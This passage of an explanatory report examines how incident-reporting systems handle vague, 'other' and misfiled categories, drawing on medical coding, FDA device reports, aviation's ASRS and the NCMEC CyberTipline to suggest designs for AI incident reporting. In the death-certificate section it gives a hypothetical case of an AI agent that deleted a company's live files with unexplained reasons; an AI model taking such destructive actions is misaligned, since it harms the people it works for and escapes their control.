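The rule still permits a vague answer but requires a reason, and the two remarks distinguish an incomplete record from a fact that the doctor couldn't establish. The detail it covers, the side of the body, is nearly always easy to get. If the patient's own doctor didn't record it, the CDC's guidelines let coders take it from the notes of a nurse or another clinician.

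There appears to be no published study of whether the edit made claims more specific. A useful one would compare the share of claims with an unspecified side before and after April 2022, count how often hospitals used each remark, and check a sample of claims against patients' records. Without the last step, researchers couldn't tell whether a fall in unspecified codes came from better coding or from guessing. A random guess of left or right for a condition on one side would be correct about half the time, and the claim would pass either way.

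Some private insurers are stricter. Priority Health announced in *"Unspecified Codes" clinical edit goes into effect on Oct. 11, 2022* that it would deny certain unspecified codes on hospital claims. This gives hospitals a stronger reason to check the record for a more specific code, but also to guess one.

### When "unspecified" is the right answer

A doctor may know that a patient has pneumonia without knowing which organism caused it. The CDC's guidelines say unspecified codes are acceptable and even necessary in such cases, and that coders should record each visit to the level of certainty known at the time. They also say it is inappropriate to choose a specific code that the record doesn't support, or to run medically unnecessary tests just to find one. If a hospital reports no unspecified codes, there is some reason to suspect it of doing one or the other.

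Payment can instead encourage specific diagnoses. In October 2007, at the start of its 2008 fiscal year, Medicare began sorting hospital stays into more severity tiers. According to MDedge's *sore loser*, an advice column for hospital doctors, "acute systolic heart failure" counted as a major complication under the new rules, while heart failure recorded without a type or acuity counted as no complication. In the payment group for heart failure and shock, The Hospitalist gives a weight of 1.2565 for patients with a major complication, about 43% higher than the 0.8765 for those with none.

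Hospitals responded quickly. MedPAC (2010), the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, found that in 124 diagnosis groups the share of cases in the best-paid tier rose by at least 5 percentage points in 2008. Patients appeared sicker than they would have under the old system. MedPAC later agreed with an estimate that the new groups and improved coding had together raised payments by $6.9 billion over 2008 and 2009.

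MedPAC described hospitals as claiming credit they were legitimately entitled to, and many of the new details were probably true, so this isn't proof of false precision. But hospitals will use certain words more often when they are paid for using them, and payment data alone can't show whether the records became more accurate or more exaggerated. AI companies have the opposite incentive, since a precise report may bring a lawsuit or an investigation. They might prefer a vague heading, or a specific one that makes the event look minor.

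### What transfers to AI incidents?

Medicine has advantages that AI reporting mostly lacks. A doctor can examine the patient, and an autopsy can often settle what went wrong. Doctors learn the same names for organs and diseases, and hospitals employ people to apply the codes. The people who report AI incidents may be engineers, lawyers or members of the public with no training in classification, and even researchers disagree about basic terms such as "misuse". If doctors often get the underlying cause wrong under better conditions, readers have some reason to doubt a specific root cause in an AI report until someone has checked it.

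Unlike doctors, AI companies may have complete logs of what a system did, and they can run the same model again under similar conditions, although it may not behave the same way twice. The logs can make some vague answers harder to excuse. A company should nearly always know which version of a model was running, much as a hospital should know which leg it treated, so a check like Medicare's would suit that question. The check would be much less suitable for a question about why the model acted as it did, because the correct answer may be that nobody knows.

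AI incident reports could also borrow the layout of the death certificate, where the certifier enters the immediate cause first and then works backward one step at a time. Norway's electronic version has four lines for this. For an AI agent that deleted a company's files, the lines might read "files lost," "agent ran a delete command," "agent had permission to change live data," and "reason for the command unknown." A reporter who doesn't know the last step can still record the other three, and readers can see which step is unknown.

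Redistribution is currently a poor fit for AI incidents. The GBD can use tens of millions of detailed death certificates to estimate the causes of deaths with vague certificates, whereas the AI Incident Database had only about 1,600 incidents by mid-2026, many without detailed labels. Redistribution also can move cases only to causes already on the list. This is tolerable for national death statistics because most people die of familiar diseases, but in an AI database it would move the first reports of a new kind of failure out of "other" and spread them among existing categories.

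## What goes unseen when hospital and medical device reports are misfiled?

A death certificate records that someone died, but a medical device report can be filed under "malfunction" even when its narrative describes a death. The heading can affect whether an expert reads the report. Counting "other" and "unknown" answers would not reveal this misfiling, just as it would not reveal over-broad headings.

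The best-studied example is MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience), a public database of medical device reports run by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). According to FDA's *MDR Data Files*, it receives more than two million device reports a year. Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must report certain events, and doctors and patients can report voluntarily. A manufacturer classifies each report as a death, an injury, a malfunction or "other", and also writes a narrative.

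### Deaths under other headings

Lalani and colleagues (2021), in *Reporting of Death in US Food and Drug Administration Medical Device Adverse Event Reports*, estimated how often the narrative describes a death that the category doesn't show. They worked roughly as follows:

1. A program searched reports from the end of 1991 to April 2020 for terms that suggest a death, such as "patient expired". It flagged 290,141 reports.
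2. Reporters had filed 151,145 of these as deaths. The other 138,996 were under injury, malfunction or "other", or had no category.
3. The researchers read a random sample of 1,000 reports from the second group and found that the patient had died in about 23% of them.
4. They applied that share to the whole group, which gave an estimate of 31,552 reports.

The estimate of 31,552 is 22.7% of 138,996, which matches the 227 deaths in the sample. With the margin of error, the share could be 20% to 25%, or about 28,000 to 35,000 in total. Without the manual check, the search would have overstated the problem more than fourfold, because most of the flagged reports in this group didn't involve a death.

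The study also gives a figure of 17%, which answers a different question.

| | 23% | 17% |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Of the flagged reports that were not filed as deaths, how many involved one? | Of the flagged reports that involved a death, how many were not filed as one? |
| Deaths under other headings | 31,552 | 31,552 |
| Divided by | 138,996 | 182,697 (151,145 + 31,552) |

The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists' article *Medical device-related deaths being 'miscategorized' in key US database, study finds* gives 23% as the share of reports about patients who died. The correct share is 17%, though the two figures are easy to confuse.

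Even 17% may be too low, because the search can't find deaths that the narrative leaves out or describes in unexpected words. The calculation also assumes that every report filed as a death involved a death. If some didn't, the denominator should be smaller and the percentage higher.

### Who reads a report filed as a malfunction?

Lalani and colleagues write that the FDA routinely reviews every report filed as a death, but not every report of an injury or malfunction. ICIJ reports that the agency lacks the capacity to review most reports not filed as deaths. But an FDA spokesperson told MedTech Dive, a trade news site, that the agency reviews all device reports, whatever their category.

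Both accounts could be true if "review" can mean anything from a quick sort to a close reading by a doctor. If only reports filed as deaths get the close reading, a death filed as a malfunction could go unnoticed. The number of reports also grew from about 65,000 a month in 2014 to about 150,000 a month in 2021, according to MedTech Dive.

Lalani and colleagues estimated how many deaths were filed under other headings. They did not estimate how long the FDA took to notice those deaths, so their percentages don't show whether misfiling kept a dangerous device on the market, although that is plausible.

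Some events never reach the database, so better categories would not help anyone find them. Between 2002 and 2013, 32,000 women reported problems with the contraceptive implant Essure to its manufacturer, but the FDA received 1,023 reports.

### Did these reports belong under "death"?

The FDA's main reply is that a report can mention a death that the device did not cause. FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* limits the "death" category to cases where the reporter believes the device caused or may have contributed to the death. An FDA spokesperson added that many of the disputed reports concerned devices in Class III, the highest-risk class, and that people who use these devices are often already very ill.

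The mix of devices partly supports this. Among all flagged reports, the largest group (13.3%) concerned ventricular assist devices, which are pumps that support a failing heart, and the second largest (8.7%) concerned a fluid concentrate for dialysis. Patients who need either can die of their illness while the product works properly. But the third largest group (5%) concerned contraceptive implants, and most women who use those presumably don't have a life-threatening illness.

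Lalani and colleagues describe a stricter rule, writing that the FDA also requires reports to be categorized as "death" when the cause of death is unknown. The agency's web page doesn't mention unknown causes, although its phrase "may have been" a factor would seem to cover many of them. Under the stricter rule, a manufacturer needs a reason to rule out the device before choosing another category.

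An estimated 31,552 of the flagged reports described a death under another heading, but the number that broke the rule is probably lower. Finding that number would require judging the device's possible role in each case, and many narratives may lack the detail to do so. Madris Kinard, a co-author whose company developed the search software, told MedTech Dive that a mislabeled report doesn't always mean an unsafe device directly caused the death.

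Part of the problem is that one field has to record both whether the patient died and whether the device might have contributed. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, maintains a separate list of codes that now keeps these two questions apart, and the FDA uses it. IMDRF (2026), in a coding guide for companies and hospitals, explains the code "Death Not Related to Reported Adverse Event" with an example. Someone applies a defibrillator to a patient who has collapsed, the patient dies, and the manufacturer's review shows that the device worked properly. With this code, a reader can find the death and see that the manufacturer ruled the device out, though the manufacturer could be wrong.

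### What has changed since the study?

The FDA has gradually stopped accepting incomplete electronic reports, according to its *eMDR System Enhancements*. Since 2017 the system has rejected reports that lack an event type or a description of the event. Since 2022 it has also rejected those without problem codes, and since 2024 a manufacturer's first report has needed every type of code. These checks prevent blank fields, but a company can still choose the wrong event type or a code that means "not enough information".

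The codes used in FDA medical device reports separate two kinds of vague answer. "Appropriate Term/Code Not Available" is for a problem that the list doesn't cover (other specified), and "Insufficient Information" is for a report with too little detail (unspecified). FDA's *How to Code an MDR Adverse Event Report* tells manufacturers to replace temporary codes, such as "Conclusion Not Yet Available", in a follow-up report once the investigation is complete.

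In one of IMDRF's examples, a manufacturer first hears only that a ventilator was "inoperative" and that its error log showed a data fault. The manufacturer codes the data fault and adds "Insufficient Device Problem Information". When it later learns that the ventilator kept restarting, it replaces the second code with "Failure to Power Up". MAUDE might not show the replacement because, according to FDA, the database adds information from follow-up reports to the problems already listed. A count of "insufficient information" reports could therefore include some that the manufacturer has since clarified.

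Some codes still cover very different situations. IMDRF's examples use "Cause Not Established" for the defibrillator that worked properly. They also use it for a powered wheelchair that reportedly rolled into a busy intersection on its own, where the manufacturer found no fault that would explain the movement. Only another code, "Device Problem Excluded", shows that the manufacturer had cleared the defibrillator.

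In March 2026 the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), a single database meant to replace MAUDE and several others. The agency planned to include device reports by the end of May, and later scheduled the switch of its electronic device reporting for July 27. *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, explains that companies' reporting duties stay the same. The new system publishes reports almost immediately and lets users chart them and compare products. More people may notice a pattern, but a chart of deaths by device will still leave out deaths that manufacturers filed as malfunctions. The FDA's announcement describes moving old reports to AEMS but doesn't mention correcting their categories.

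### AI-enabled devices in the same database

Researchers who study AI-enabled devices in MAUDE must first identify which devices use AI. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*, a 2026 review of several countries' databases, explains that the standard names for medical devices include no codes for AI. The researchers had to screen reports by hand because automated text analysis wasn't accurate enough. An AI failure can therefore be hard to find even if the manufacturer filled in every field correctly.

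Three 2025 studies have counted the reports: *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic and colleagues), *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices*, and *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*.

| Study | Reports | Malfunctions | Injuries | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babic and colleagues | 943 | 91% | n/a | 2 |
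| *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis* | Over 1,460 | About 92% | 7.8% | n/a |
| *Benefit-Risk Reporting* | 489 | 94% | 6% | 1 |

The totals differ, probably because the studies covered different devices and years. Many of the same reports may appear in more than one study, so the similar percentages can't be treated as three independent findings. Still, nearly all the reports are filed under "malfunction." In the third study, the entropy of the event type is only about 0.35 bits, compared with 1.58 bits if the three types were equally common. On average, knowing the event type therefore provides at most 0.35 bits of information about anything else, including what went wrong.

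*From model failure to system harm* (2026), a review of AI safety in health care, cites an analysis of the narratives in 266 reports on machine-learning devices. About 16% described actual harm, 9% consequences for the delivery of care, and 4% near misses. MAUDE has no event type for a near miss, so most of those are presumably under "malfunction". The 16% is about twice the share of injuries in the table, but the samples differ and "harm" may be broader than "injury", so the gap doesn't prove misfiling.

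Babic and colleagues found the opposite filing error from Lalani and colleagues. Their two reports filed as deaths both concerned a blood glucose monitor made by DarioHealth, and both narratives state that the death had nothing to do with the device. In one, from November 2018, a user's wife had called to report that he had died. Two such errors would go unnoticed among the 151,145 death reports in the larger study, but correcting them here reduces the number of deaths possibly linked to AI devices from two to zero.

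### Empty fields

Babic and colleagues also found missing data in four fields of the reports on AI devices. Schneider (2025), in *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data*, describes a study of reports across MAUDE as a whole from September 2019 to December 2022. More than a million of them, or nearly 30%, were late or had a missing or invalid date. If the date is missing, a reader can't tell whether the company reported on time.

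Other blanks come from the design of the database. In FDA's downloadable files, voluntary reports have no data on the event type or where the event happened. An analyst who removed incomplete records would remove the reports that patients and doctors sent in themselves, which are already scarce because manufacturers submit over 95% of reports.

For the place of the event, the same files allow several non-answers besides a blank: "other", "unknown", "no information", "not applicable" and "invalid data". These distinctions could be useful, but only if reporters apply them consistently.

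### Can the codes describe an algorithm's failure?

Device problem codes have 27 top-level categories. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) identifies one that covers software, both ordinary programs and AI. A more specific code, "Program or Algorithm Execution Failure", has a count of only four in the list of common problems in *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis*. Algorithms may fail more often than that, because an AI system that runs normally and gives the wrong answer hasn't obviously had an "execution failure", and the reporter may see only the wrong answer.

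IMDRF's guide shows how to code an example case in which an AI system that checks chest X-rays failed to flag pneumonia in a 73-year-old patient with chronic lung disease, who then needed intensive care.

| Fact in the narrative | Code |
|---|---|
| The system missed the pneumonia | False Negative Result |
| The part involved was the software | Computer Software |
| It mistook signs common in chronic lung disease for normal variation | Artificial Intelligence Training/Validation Problem Identified |
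| Its training data had too few older patients with other illnesses | Cause Traced to Artificial Intelligence Training/Validation Process |
| The problem appeared only in version 2.3, after an update | None |

The codes can record an AI failure, but the two that mention AI describe the manufacturer's findings and conclusion. Until the investigation is complete, the report shows only a false negative and a software component. If the manufacturer never finds the cause, the report may never show more than that.

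The last row matters because it suggests a different remedy. If the training data has too few X-rays of older patients, that is a reason to add more. If the failure began with an update, the hospital could return to the previous version while the manufacturer checks what else the update broke. Updates are common. *From model failure to system harm* cites a finding that 44.9% of FDA-approved radiology AI devices had gone through software updates. Yet FDA's list of MAUDE fields has none specifically for the software version, so the update can easily end up recorded only in the narrative.

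Some loss of detail is deliberate. IMDRF keeps its codes for root causes broad and expects the text of the report to supply the details. It also suggests that manufacturers create more specific codes for their own use and submit the official, broader ones to regulators. A company might therefore be able to count a particular kind of AI failure that the regulator can't.

A company that often has to choose "code not available" can propose a new code. IMDRF's *Adverse Event Terminology Working Group Update* (2026) reports that the group received 380 requests in its latest yearly review and accepted 128 changes. But companies don't all adopt the changes at once. According to FDA, they could start using the 2025 changes in October of that year, and those with their own reporting software have until the end of March 2027. During those 18 months, a rise in reports under a new code could therefore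 come from more companies using the code rather than from more adverse events.

### "Miscellaneous" reports in hospitals

Hospital staff also report falls, medication errors and other events in internal systems, where the forms usually include a heading such as "miscellaneous" or "other". Reading thousands of these written accounts takes a long time, so some researchers use topic modeling. A program groups words that tend to occur together into topics, without using the form's headings. A person then reads examples and decides what each topic is about.

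Fong and Ratwani (2015), in *An Evaluation of Patient Safety Event Report Categories Using Unsupervised Topic Modeling*, applied topic modeling to a large collection of hospital reports. They used entropy to compare the topics with the categories that staff had chosen. If nearly all the reports on a topic are in one category, the entropy is low and the category probably works. If the reports are spread over many categories, staff may have had no obvious place to put them. Some topics matched existing categories, but others were new and would not have been easy to notice from the category counts.

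A new topic found by topic modeling may reflect a new kind of event, but it may also reflect a ward's writing habits or a phrase that staff copy from one report to the next. Topic modeling is therefore more useful for choosing which "miscellaneous" reports to read together than for deciding what the new headings should be.

### England's change of system

England gradually replaced its National Reporting and Learning System, which had collected reports from the National Health Service since 2003, with a new service called Learn from Patient Safety Events. The old system closed in June 2024. In the new one, staff first classify each report as an incident, a risk, a poor outcome or an example of good care, so they can record a hazard that hasn't hurt anyone as a risk instead of an incident with no harm. They also grade physical and psychological harm separately, where the old system had one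 scale.

The new questions also make it hard to compare the years before and after the change. No published study appears to have tested whether staff now choose vague categories less often, or whether the specific ones they choose are more accurate. A lower share of "other" wouldn't be enough to show improvement, because staff could be choosing specific categories that are wrong. A fairer test would have the same reviewers categorize narratives from both systems without seeing the original categories, then check how often staff had chosen the right one.

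## Why do reporters choose vague categories?

Some reporters choose "other" or "unknown" because they lack the time, the facts or a category that fits. Others know what happened but would rather not say. Both groups can produce the same entry, so researchers usually have to infer the motive from how reporters respond to changes in the form, the rules or the pressure on them.

### Innocent causes

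The best-supported innocent reason for choosing a vague category is that the reporter doesn't know enough to choose a specific one. A doctor without a CT scanner often can't tell which kind of stroke a patient had. Similarly, when a hospital's AI system misses a case of pneumonia, staff can see the wrong answer but not the reason for it.

Confusing definitions also seem to lead reporters to choose vague categories. The training studies in Myanmar and elsewhere suggest that doctors give fewer ill-defined causes of death after a course on completing the certificates. A course can't supply missing facts about a patient, so at least some of those doctors had probably misunderstood how to fill in the form. Definitions may cause more trouble in AI reporting, where even trained coders struggled to separate improper use from malicious use.

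The evidence on time pressure is weaker. Busy clinicians may pick the first option that looks close enough, according to the study of injury codes in US military clinics, but the study didn't measure how often they do. It is also plausible, but not established, that people choose "other" because the form makes it the easiest answer. Norway's experience with electronic death certificates suggests that a form's design affects the answers, but nobody there tested what happens when "other" moves from the top of a list to the bottom.

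### Strategic causes

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviews reporting schemes in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and health care. Research cited in the paper finds that fear of being identified, and then punished or embarrassed, is a primary reason individuals don't report. The fear persists even in anonymous schemes. It also affects reports made within an organization if the law requires the organization to pass them on with names attached.

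Those findings are about whether people report at all. The same fear could lead someone who has to report to choose a vaguer category, but that is an inference.

The evidence about companies is more direct. In one study that Wei and Heim cite, carmakers under investigation by NHTSA denied that defects existed, answered questions in misleading and confusing language, and argued that the problems were unrelated to safety. One later voluntarily recalled vehicles for the same issues NHTSA had identified. Another study found that when states didn't require companies to report the theft of encrypted data, companies used this exemption even if the thieves had also taken the encryption key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell 13.1% in states that closed the loophole.

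In both studies, companies took advantage of unclear or incomplete rules to avoid scrutiny, but neither study counted "other" entries. The motive is also unknown in many cases that look suspicious, including Tesla's "Other, see Narrative" and the patient deaths that device makers filed as malfunctions.

### A simple cost comparison

Suppose a company is deciding how to report an incident that it understands well. The figures below are invented.

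| | Specific report | Vague report |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time | $60 | $10 |
| Chance of an investigation | 20% | 2% |
| Cost of an investigation | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Expected cost of investigation | $10,000 | $1,000 |
| Expected total | $10,060 | $1,010 |

The vague report costs the company $9,050 less, and only $50 of that comes from the time saved. A shorter form would therefore do little to persuade this company to choose a specific category. It could have much more effect on a reporter who has no reason to fear an investigation, because the $50 is then the whole difference.

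Suppose the authority audits 5% of vague reports and fines companies that could have been more specific. The expected fine has to exceed $9,050, so the fine has to exceed $9,050 / 0.05, or $181,000, which is more than three times the cost of the investigation the company was trying to avoid. If auditors recognized only half of the unjustified cases, the minimum fine would double to $362,000.

An authority could instead remove the advantage of being vague. If it investigated vague reports as often as specific ones, the gap would shrink to $50, and a fine of just over $1,000 would be enough.

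Large fines for vagueness could also encourage inaccurate specific answers. If auditors wrongly penalized one in ten honest "unknown" answers, each such answer would carry an expected cost of about $905 (5% × 10% × $181,000), which the reporter could avoid by guessing. A dishonest reporter could choose a specific heading that makes the incident look minor. If that heading also brought only a 2% chance of investigation, the report would cost $1,060 and avoid the fine for vagueness, so the authority would have to check specific answers too.

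The model leaves out professional duty, which leads many doctors and engineers to report accurately even when it is against their own interests. It also omits the value of preventing the next incident, the damage to a company's reputation if someone later exposes a misleading report, and the possibility that a vague report itself attracts attention. It treats the company as one decision-maker, although the engineer who fills in the form may not be the person who would pay for an investigation.

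### How aviation changes the incentives

In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a voluntary program for reporting safety problems. It had NASA run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which collects the reports, because NASA has no power to punish pilots or airlines. The rules are in FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021). A report goes through roughly these steps:

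1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or other person describes the event on a form designed for their job. Their name and contact details go on a separate strip.
2. NASA screens the report. If it describes an accident or a crime, NASA forwards it to the authorities with the name attached.
3. For any other report, NASA can use the strip to contact the reporter and ask for missing details.
4. NASA stamps the strip with the time, returns it as a receipt and keeps no copy. It also deletes other details that could identify the people involved.

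The FAA promises not to ask NASA for these reports or use them to punish anyone, except in cases of accidents and crimes. It can still learn about a violation in another way, for example from radar. If it does, it may formally find that the pilot broke a rule, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's license if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It didn't involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
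- The FAA hasn't found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that they reported to NASA within 10 days.

Confidentiality makes it very unlikely that a specific report will lead to an investigation, and the waiver gives the pilot a reason to file one. The protection doesn't cover deliberate violations or events that end in an accident.

NASA also does much of the classification itself. According to NASA ASRS's *ASRS Database Online*, the public database contains reporters' narratives and information that expert analysts coded from the reports. A reporter who isn't sure which heading fits can therefore leave much of that decision to the analysts. They are retired controllers and mechanics and active or retired pilots, and NASA ASRS doesn't let them work for the FAA or an airline while they serve as analysts.

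The design loses some detail because nobody can ask the reporter follow-up questions once NASA has returned the strip, even if a later accident makes an old report important.

### Why aviation counts can't give rates

NASA's ASRS now receives more than 10,000 reports a month, according to its newsletter, *CALLBACK*, but nobody knows what share of all events this represents. According to an FAA description of the data, some people haven't heard of the program, motives to report differ between groups, and how severe an event seems affects whether anyone reports it.

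Suppose pilots fly at the wrong altitude 1,000 times every year and report 100 of these errors. If a training course makes more pilots aware of the reporting program, they might report 150 the next year. The number of reports would rise by half with no change in safety. Dividing it by the number of flights wouldn't help, because we still wouldn't know what share of the errors pilots reported.

The waiver also makes it harder to compare types of event. A pilot who breaks an altitude rule has a personal reason to report within 10 days, while one who notices a confusing runway sign doesn't. According to NASA ASRS's *ASRS Program Briefing* (2018), two analysts then screen each report, but only selected reports are fully coded and enter the public database.

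The reports can also be wrong, since NASA doesn't verify them. The FAA notes that even senior pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from flight recorder data.

The counts can still show that a problem exists, and if the reports are accurate, they give a minimum number of events. To calculate a rate, an analyst also has to estimate how many events go unreported. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that 91% of collisions between aircraft and wildlife are reported, though those reports go to the FAA through channels other than ASRS. An analyst could use a figure like that to correct the count, but ASRS has no equivalent for most kinds of event.

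### Voluntary and mandatory channels

Wei and Heim find that few schemes are intended both for learning from incidents and for holding companies accountable for them, because the two goals often require opposite designs. The table shows the usual pattern in their case studies, though there are exceptions.

| | Voluntary | Mandatory |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Learning | Accountability |
| Typical events | Near misses and hazards | Deaths, serious injuries and other severe harm |
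| Who receives reports | Often an agency that can't punish | Usually a regulator |
| Reporter's identity | Often protected | Usually known to the agency |
| Main weakness | Too few people take part | Companies exploit gaps in the definition |

A mandatory scheme that covers only severe harm misses most of the events that people could learn from. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm, and less than 1% caused major harm. A voluntary channel can collect the less severe incidents, but only if people trust it and find it useful.

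A reporting scheme that succeeds in one industry may not succeed in another. The Federal Railroad Administration set up a confidential program modeled on aviation's ASRS and also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 US railroads joined. Some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model would transfer easily to AI. AI developers compete closely and have been reluctant to share technical information. Labor unions help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programs, but AI developers have almost no unions.

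According to a study Wei and Heim cite, state laws that require companies to report cybersecurity incidents to the attorney general reduced identity theft complaints by 10.1% on average, possibly because companies became more careful. This is evidence that reporting laws can reduce harm, but it doesn't show that the reports were specific.

Wei and Heim chose their case studies to illustrate different designs and didn't compare how often reporters in each industry gave vague answers. They suggest running separate channels for separate purposes, which is reasonable given the conflict between using reports to learn and using them to punish. However, the case studies don't show how much separate channels would improve the detail in AI reports.

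### One marker for several kinds of AI report

US law requires online companies to report suspected child sexual abuse material, online enticement and child sex trafficking to the CyberTipline. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit, runs the CyberTipline and passes the reports to the police. In a letter to NCMEC, Senate Judiciary Committee chair Grassley (2026) noted that the law doesn't prescribe what a report must contain.

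The reporting form has a single checkbox labeled "Generative AI". Pfefferkorn, in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, quotes the official definition, which is that someone believes the file contains AI-generated content. But companies also tick the box in other situations:

- A user asks a chatbot for abuse material in a text prompt.
- A user uploads a known abuse image as part of a prompt.
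- A company finds known abuse images in data it has collected to train a model.

The last of these gives no information about what AI systems are producing. Companies can explain what they mean in a text box, but they don't have to.

This caused a serious misunderstanding. In July 2025, The New York Times described a flood of AI-generated images and gave a figure of 485,000 AI-related reports, 380,000 of them from Amazon. In September, NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a wake up call* (2025) reported that AI-related reports had risen from 6,835 in the first half of 2024 to 440,419 in the first half of 2025. In January 2026, Bloomberg reported that Amazon's reports came from scanning training data and that, according to Amazon, none of them concerned AI-generated material. The article, reprinted by The Star as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026),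 quotes an NCMEC official as saying, "This is really an outlier."

Most of the reports didn't concern abuse material. Amazon (2026) told Grassley that it had filed 1,098,047 of them in 2025 and that human reviewers later confirmed only 4,376. It retracted the other 1,093,671 (99.6%). Amazon had set its scanner to flag doubtful matches so that it wouldn't miss anything. At one minute per report, reviewing them all would have taken about 18,300 hours, which may help explain why nobody did it before filing.

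NCMEC has published two versions of its 2025 figures, one in an early copy of its *Generative AI (GAI)* and the other in a later copy.

| Type of report | Early version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon AI Services, with nothing to act on | 1.1 million | Not listed |
| Abuse material that companies found in training data | 12,000+ | 12,000+ |
| Users generating or possessing AI-made abuse material | 7,000+ | 7,000+ |
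| Users trying to generate it with an uploaded file and a text prompt | 30,000+ | 30,000+ |
| Users engaging with or altering an abuse file with AI, no text prompt included | 145,000+ | 145,000+ |
| Other uses of AI | 3,000+ | 3,000+ |
| AI involved, but unclear how | 133,000+ | 200,000+ |
| Total | 1.5 million | 400,000+ |

If Amazon's reports count as vague, the residual share was about 82% in the early version and about half in the later one. The share fell because NCMEC stopped counting Amazon's reports, not because the remaining reports became more detailed. The rows in the early version also add up to roughly 70,000 fewer reports than the total, and the "unclear" row later grew by about that amount. NCMEC may have moved unsorted reports there, but the figures are too rounded to confirm this.

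The apparent trend also changed. NCMEC counted 67,000 AI-related reports in 2024, so reports increased about 22-fold in 2025 by the first total and sixfold by the second. Even the sixfold figure is uncertain, because NCMEC's 2024 count may include the 30,759 reports that Amazon AI Services filed that year.

The correction seems to have gone too far. In January, Pfefferkorn concluded that reports of AI-generated abuse material were very rare, partly because an NCMEC official had said that companies other than Amazon sent very few AI-related reports. But NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts more than 182,000 reports of offenders who possessed, generated or tried to generate such material.

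Companies also leave many AI-generated files unmarked. NCMEC staff labeled more than 158,000 images and videos from 2023 to 2025 as AI-generated, while companies had marked only about 11,000. Some companies may not have looked closely, and others may not have been able to tell.

### Reports too thin to act on

More than 10% of the reports that companies sent to the CyberTipline in 2025 didn't contain enough information for NCMEC to work out where the offense occurred. Without a location, NCMEC can't refer a report to the right local police force.

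NCMEC also marked more than 4.5 million reports as "informational", a label that covers both reports with too little information and reports of viral images that NCMEC has already received many times. Because the label combines the two, the total doesn't show how many reports lacked information.

A few companies did far worse than average, according to the NCMEC figures summarized in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026). None of Amazon AI Services' 1.1 million reports gave police anything to act on. At the dating app Grindr, the share of reports with any location information fell from 35% in 2024 to 4% in 2025. More than 90% of the reports from the AI company xAI were originally unusable. Some companies reject NCMEC's account of their work, and Meta (2026) wrote that it was disappointed by the description of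 its reports.

Amazon said it didn't have the information. In a statement to Engadget, reported in *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, it said it had warned NCMEC in 2024 that these reports wouldn't be actionable because the scanned data came from third parties. According to NCMEC, an Amazon representative said the company had designed its systems not to keep information about the content or the user. After the Senate inquiry, Amazon began including source URLs, file names and the files themselves in its reports. So at least some of the missing detail was available, but Amazon's systems had not been passing it on.

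This doesn't prove a strategic motive. The law required Amazon to report what it found but set no minimum for the contents, so filing many automatic reports with little detail was an easy way to be cautious.

Pfefferkorn and NCMEC disagree about the remedy. Pfefferkorn argues the form needs separate options for the different roles AI can play. NCMEC replied that it is modernizing the form over several years, but that even a better form depends on what companies choose to enter. Both are partly right. An option for training data would have prevented the confusion over what Amazon's reports meant, but it wouldn't have supplied a URL, and other companies identified more than 12,000 reports as training data using the existing form.

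Pressure on companies seems to have improved their reports when the form had not. After NCMEC took the problem to X Corp., an affiliated company, X Corp. intervened and xAI resubmitted all its past reports with more information about users. In August 2026, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* reported that all eight companies under inquiry had significantly improved. Grindr, for example, had resubmitted about 7,000 reports and promised to resubmit another 54,000.

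The committee credits the improvement to its own inquiry, which it opened in April. But xAI had resubmitted its reports before then, and NCMEC had seen better reports from Amazon and Grindr in early 2026. Bad publicity and direct complaints probably played a part. The August summary doesn't give the share of reports that police can now act on, so how much the reports improved is unclear.

### Should the law protect AI companies that report?

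AI companies have a stronger reason to be vague than most pilots do. California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in is about OpenAI's safeguards, not its decision to disclose the event, but other companies could conclude that a detailed report would help anyone who sues them. It is too early to tell whether they are writing vaguer reports as a result.

The case for legal protection is that it would reduce this fear. In the cost comparison, cutting the chance that a specific report leads to an investigation from 20% to 10% would reduce the gap from $9,050 to $4,050 and the necessary fine from $181,000 to $81,000. Protection could be especially useful for near misses, because a company that doesn't report one is unlikely to be caught, and there is no victim for a court to compensate.

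One argument against this protection is that victims may need the report to show what a company knew. Protection could also weaken the deterrent that seems to have made companies more careful with personal data. The aviation comparison is imperfect too, since the FAA's waiver protects individuals who make inadvertent mistakes, while an AI company may have deliberately released a risky system. Wei and Heim add that copying the FAA's close relationship with industry could raise concerns about AI companies gaining influence over their regulator. The railroad program also suggests that confidentiality alone won't persuade companies to take part.

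A narrower rule could protect only the report. Courts and regulators couldn't use it as evidence, but they could still use the company's logs, emails and witnesses. As in aviation, the rule could exclude serious harm and deliberate violations, and it could apply only to companies that report promptly and include the relevant facts they have. A company that wrote "other" when it knew the cause would then lose its protection. Some of the fear would remain, because investigators could still use the report to decide where to look.

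## Do mandatory fields and banned categories make reports more specific?

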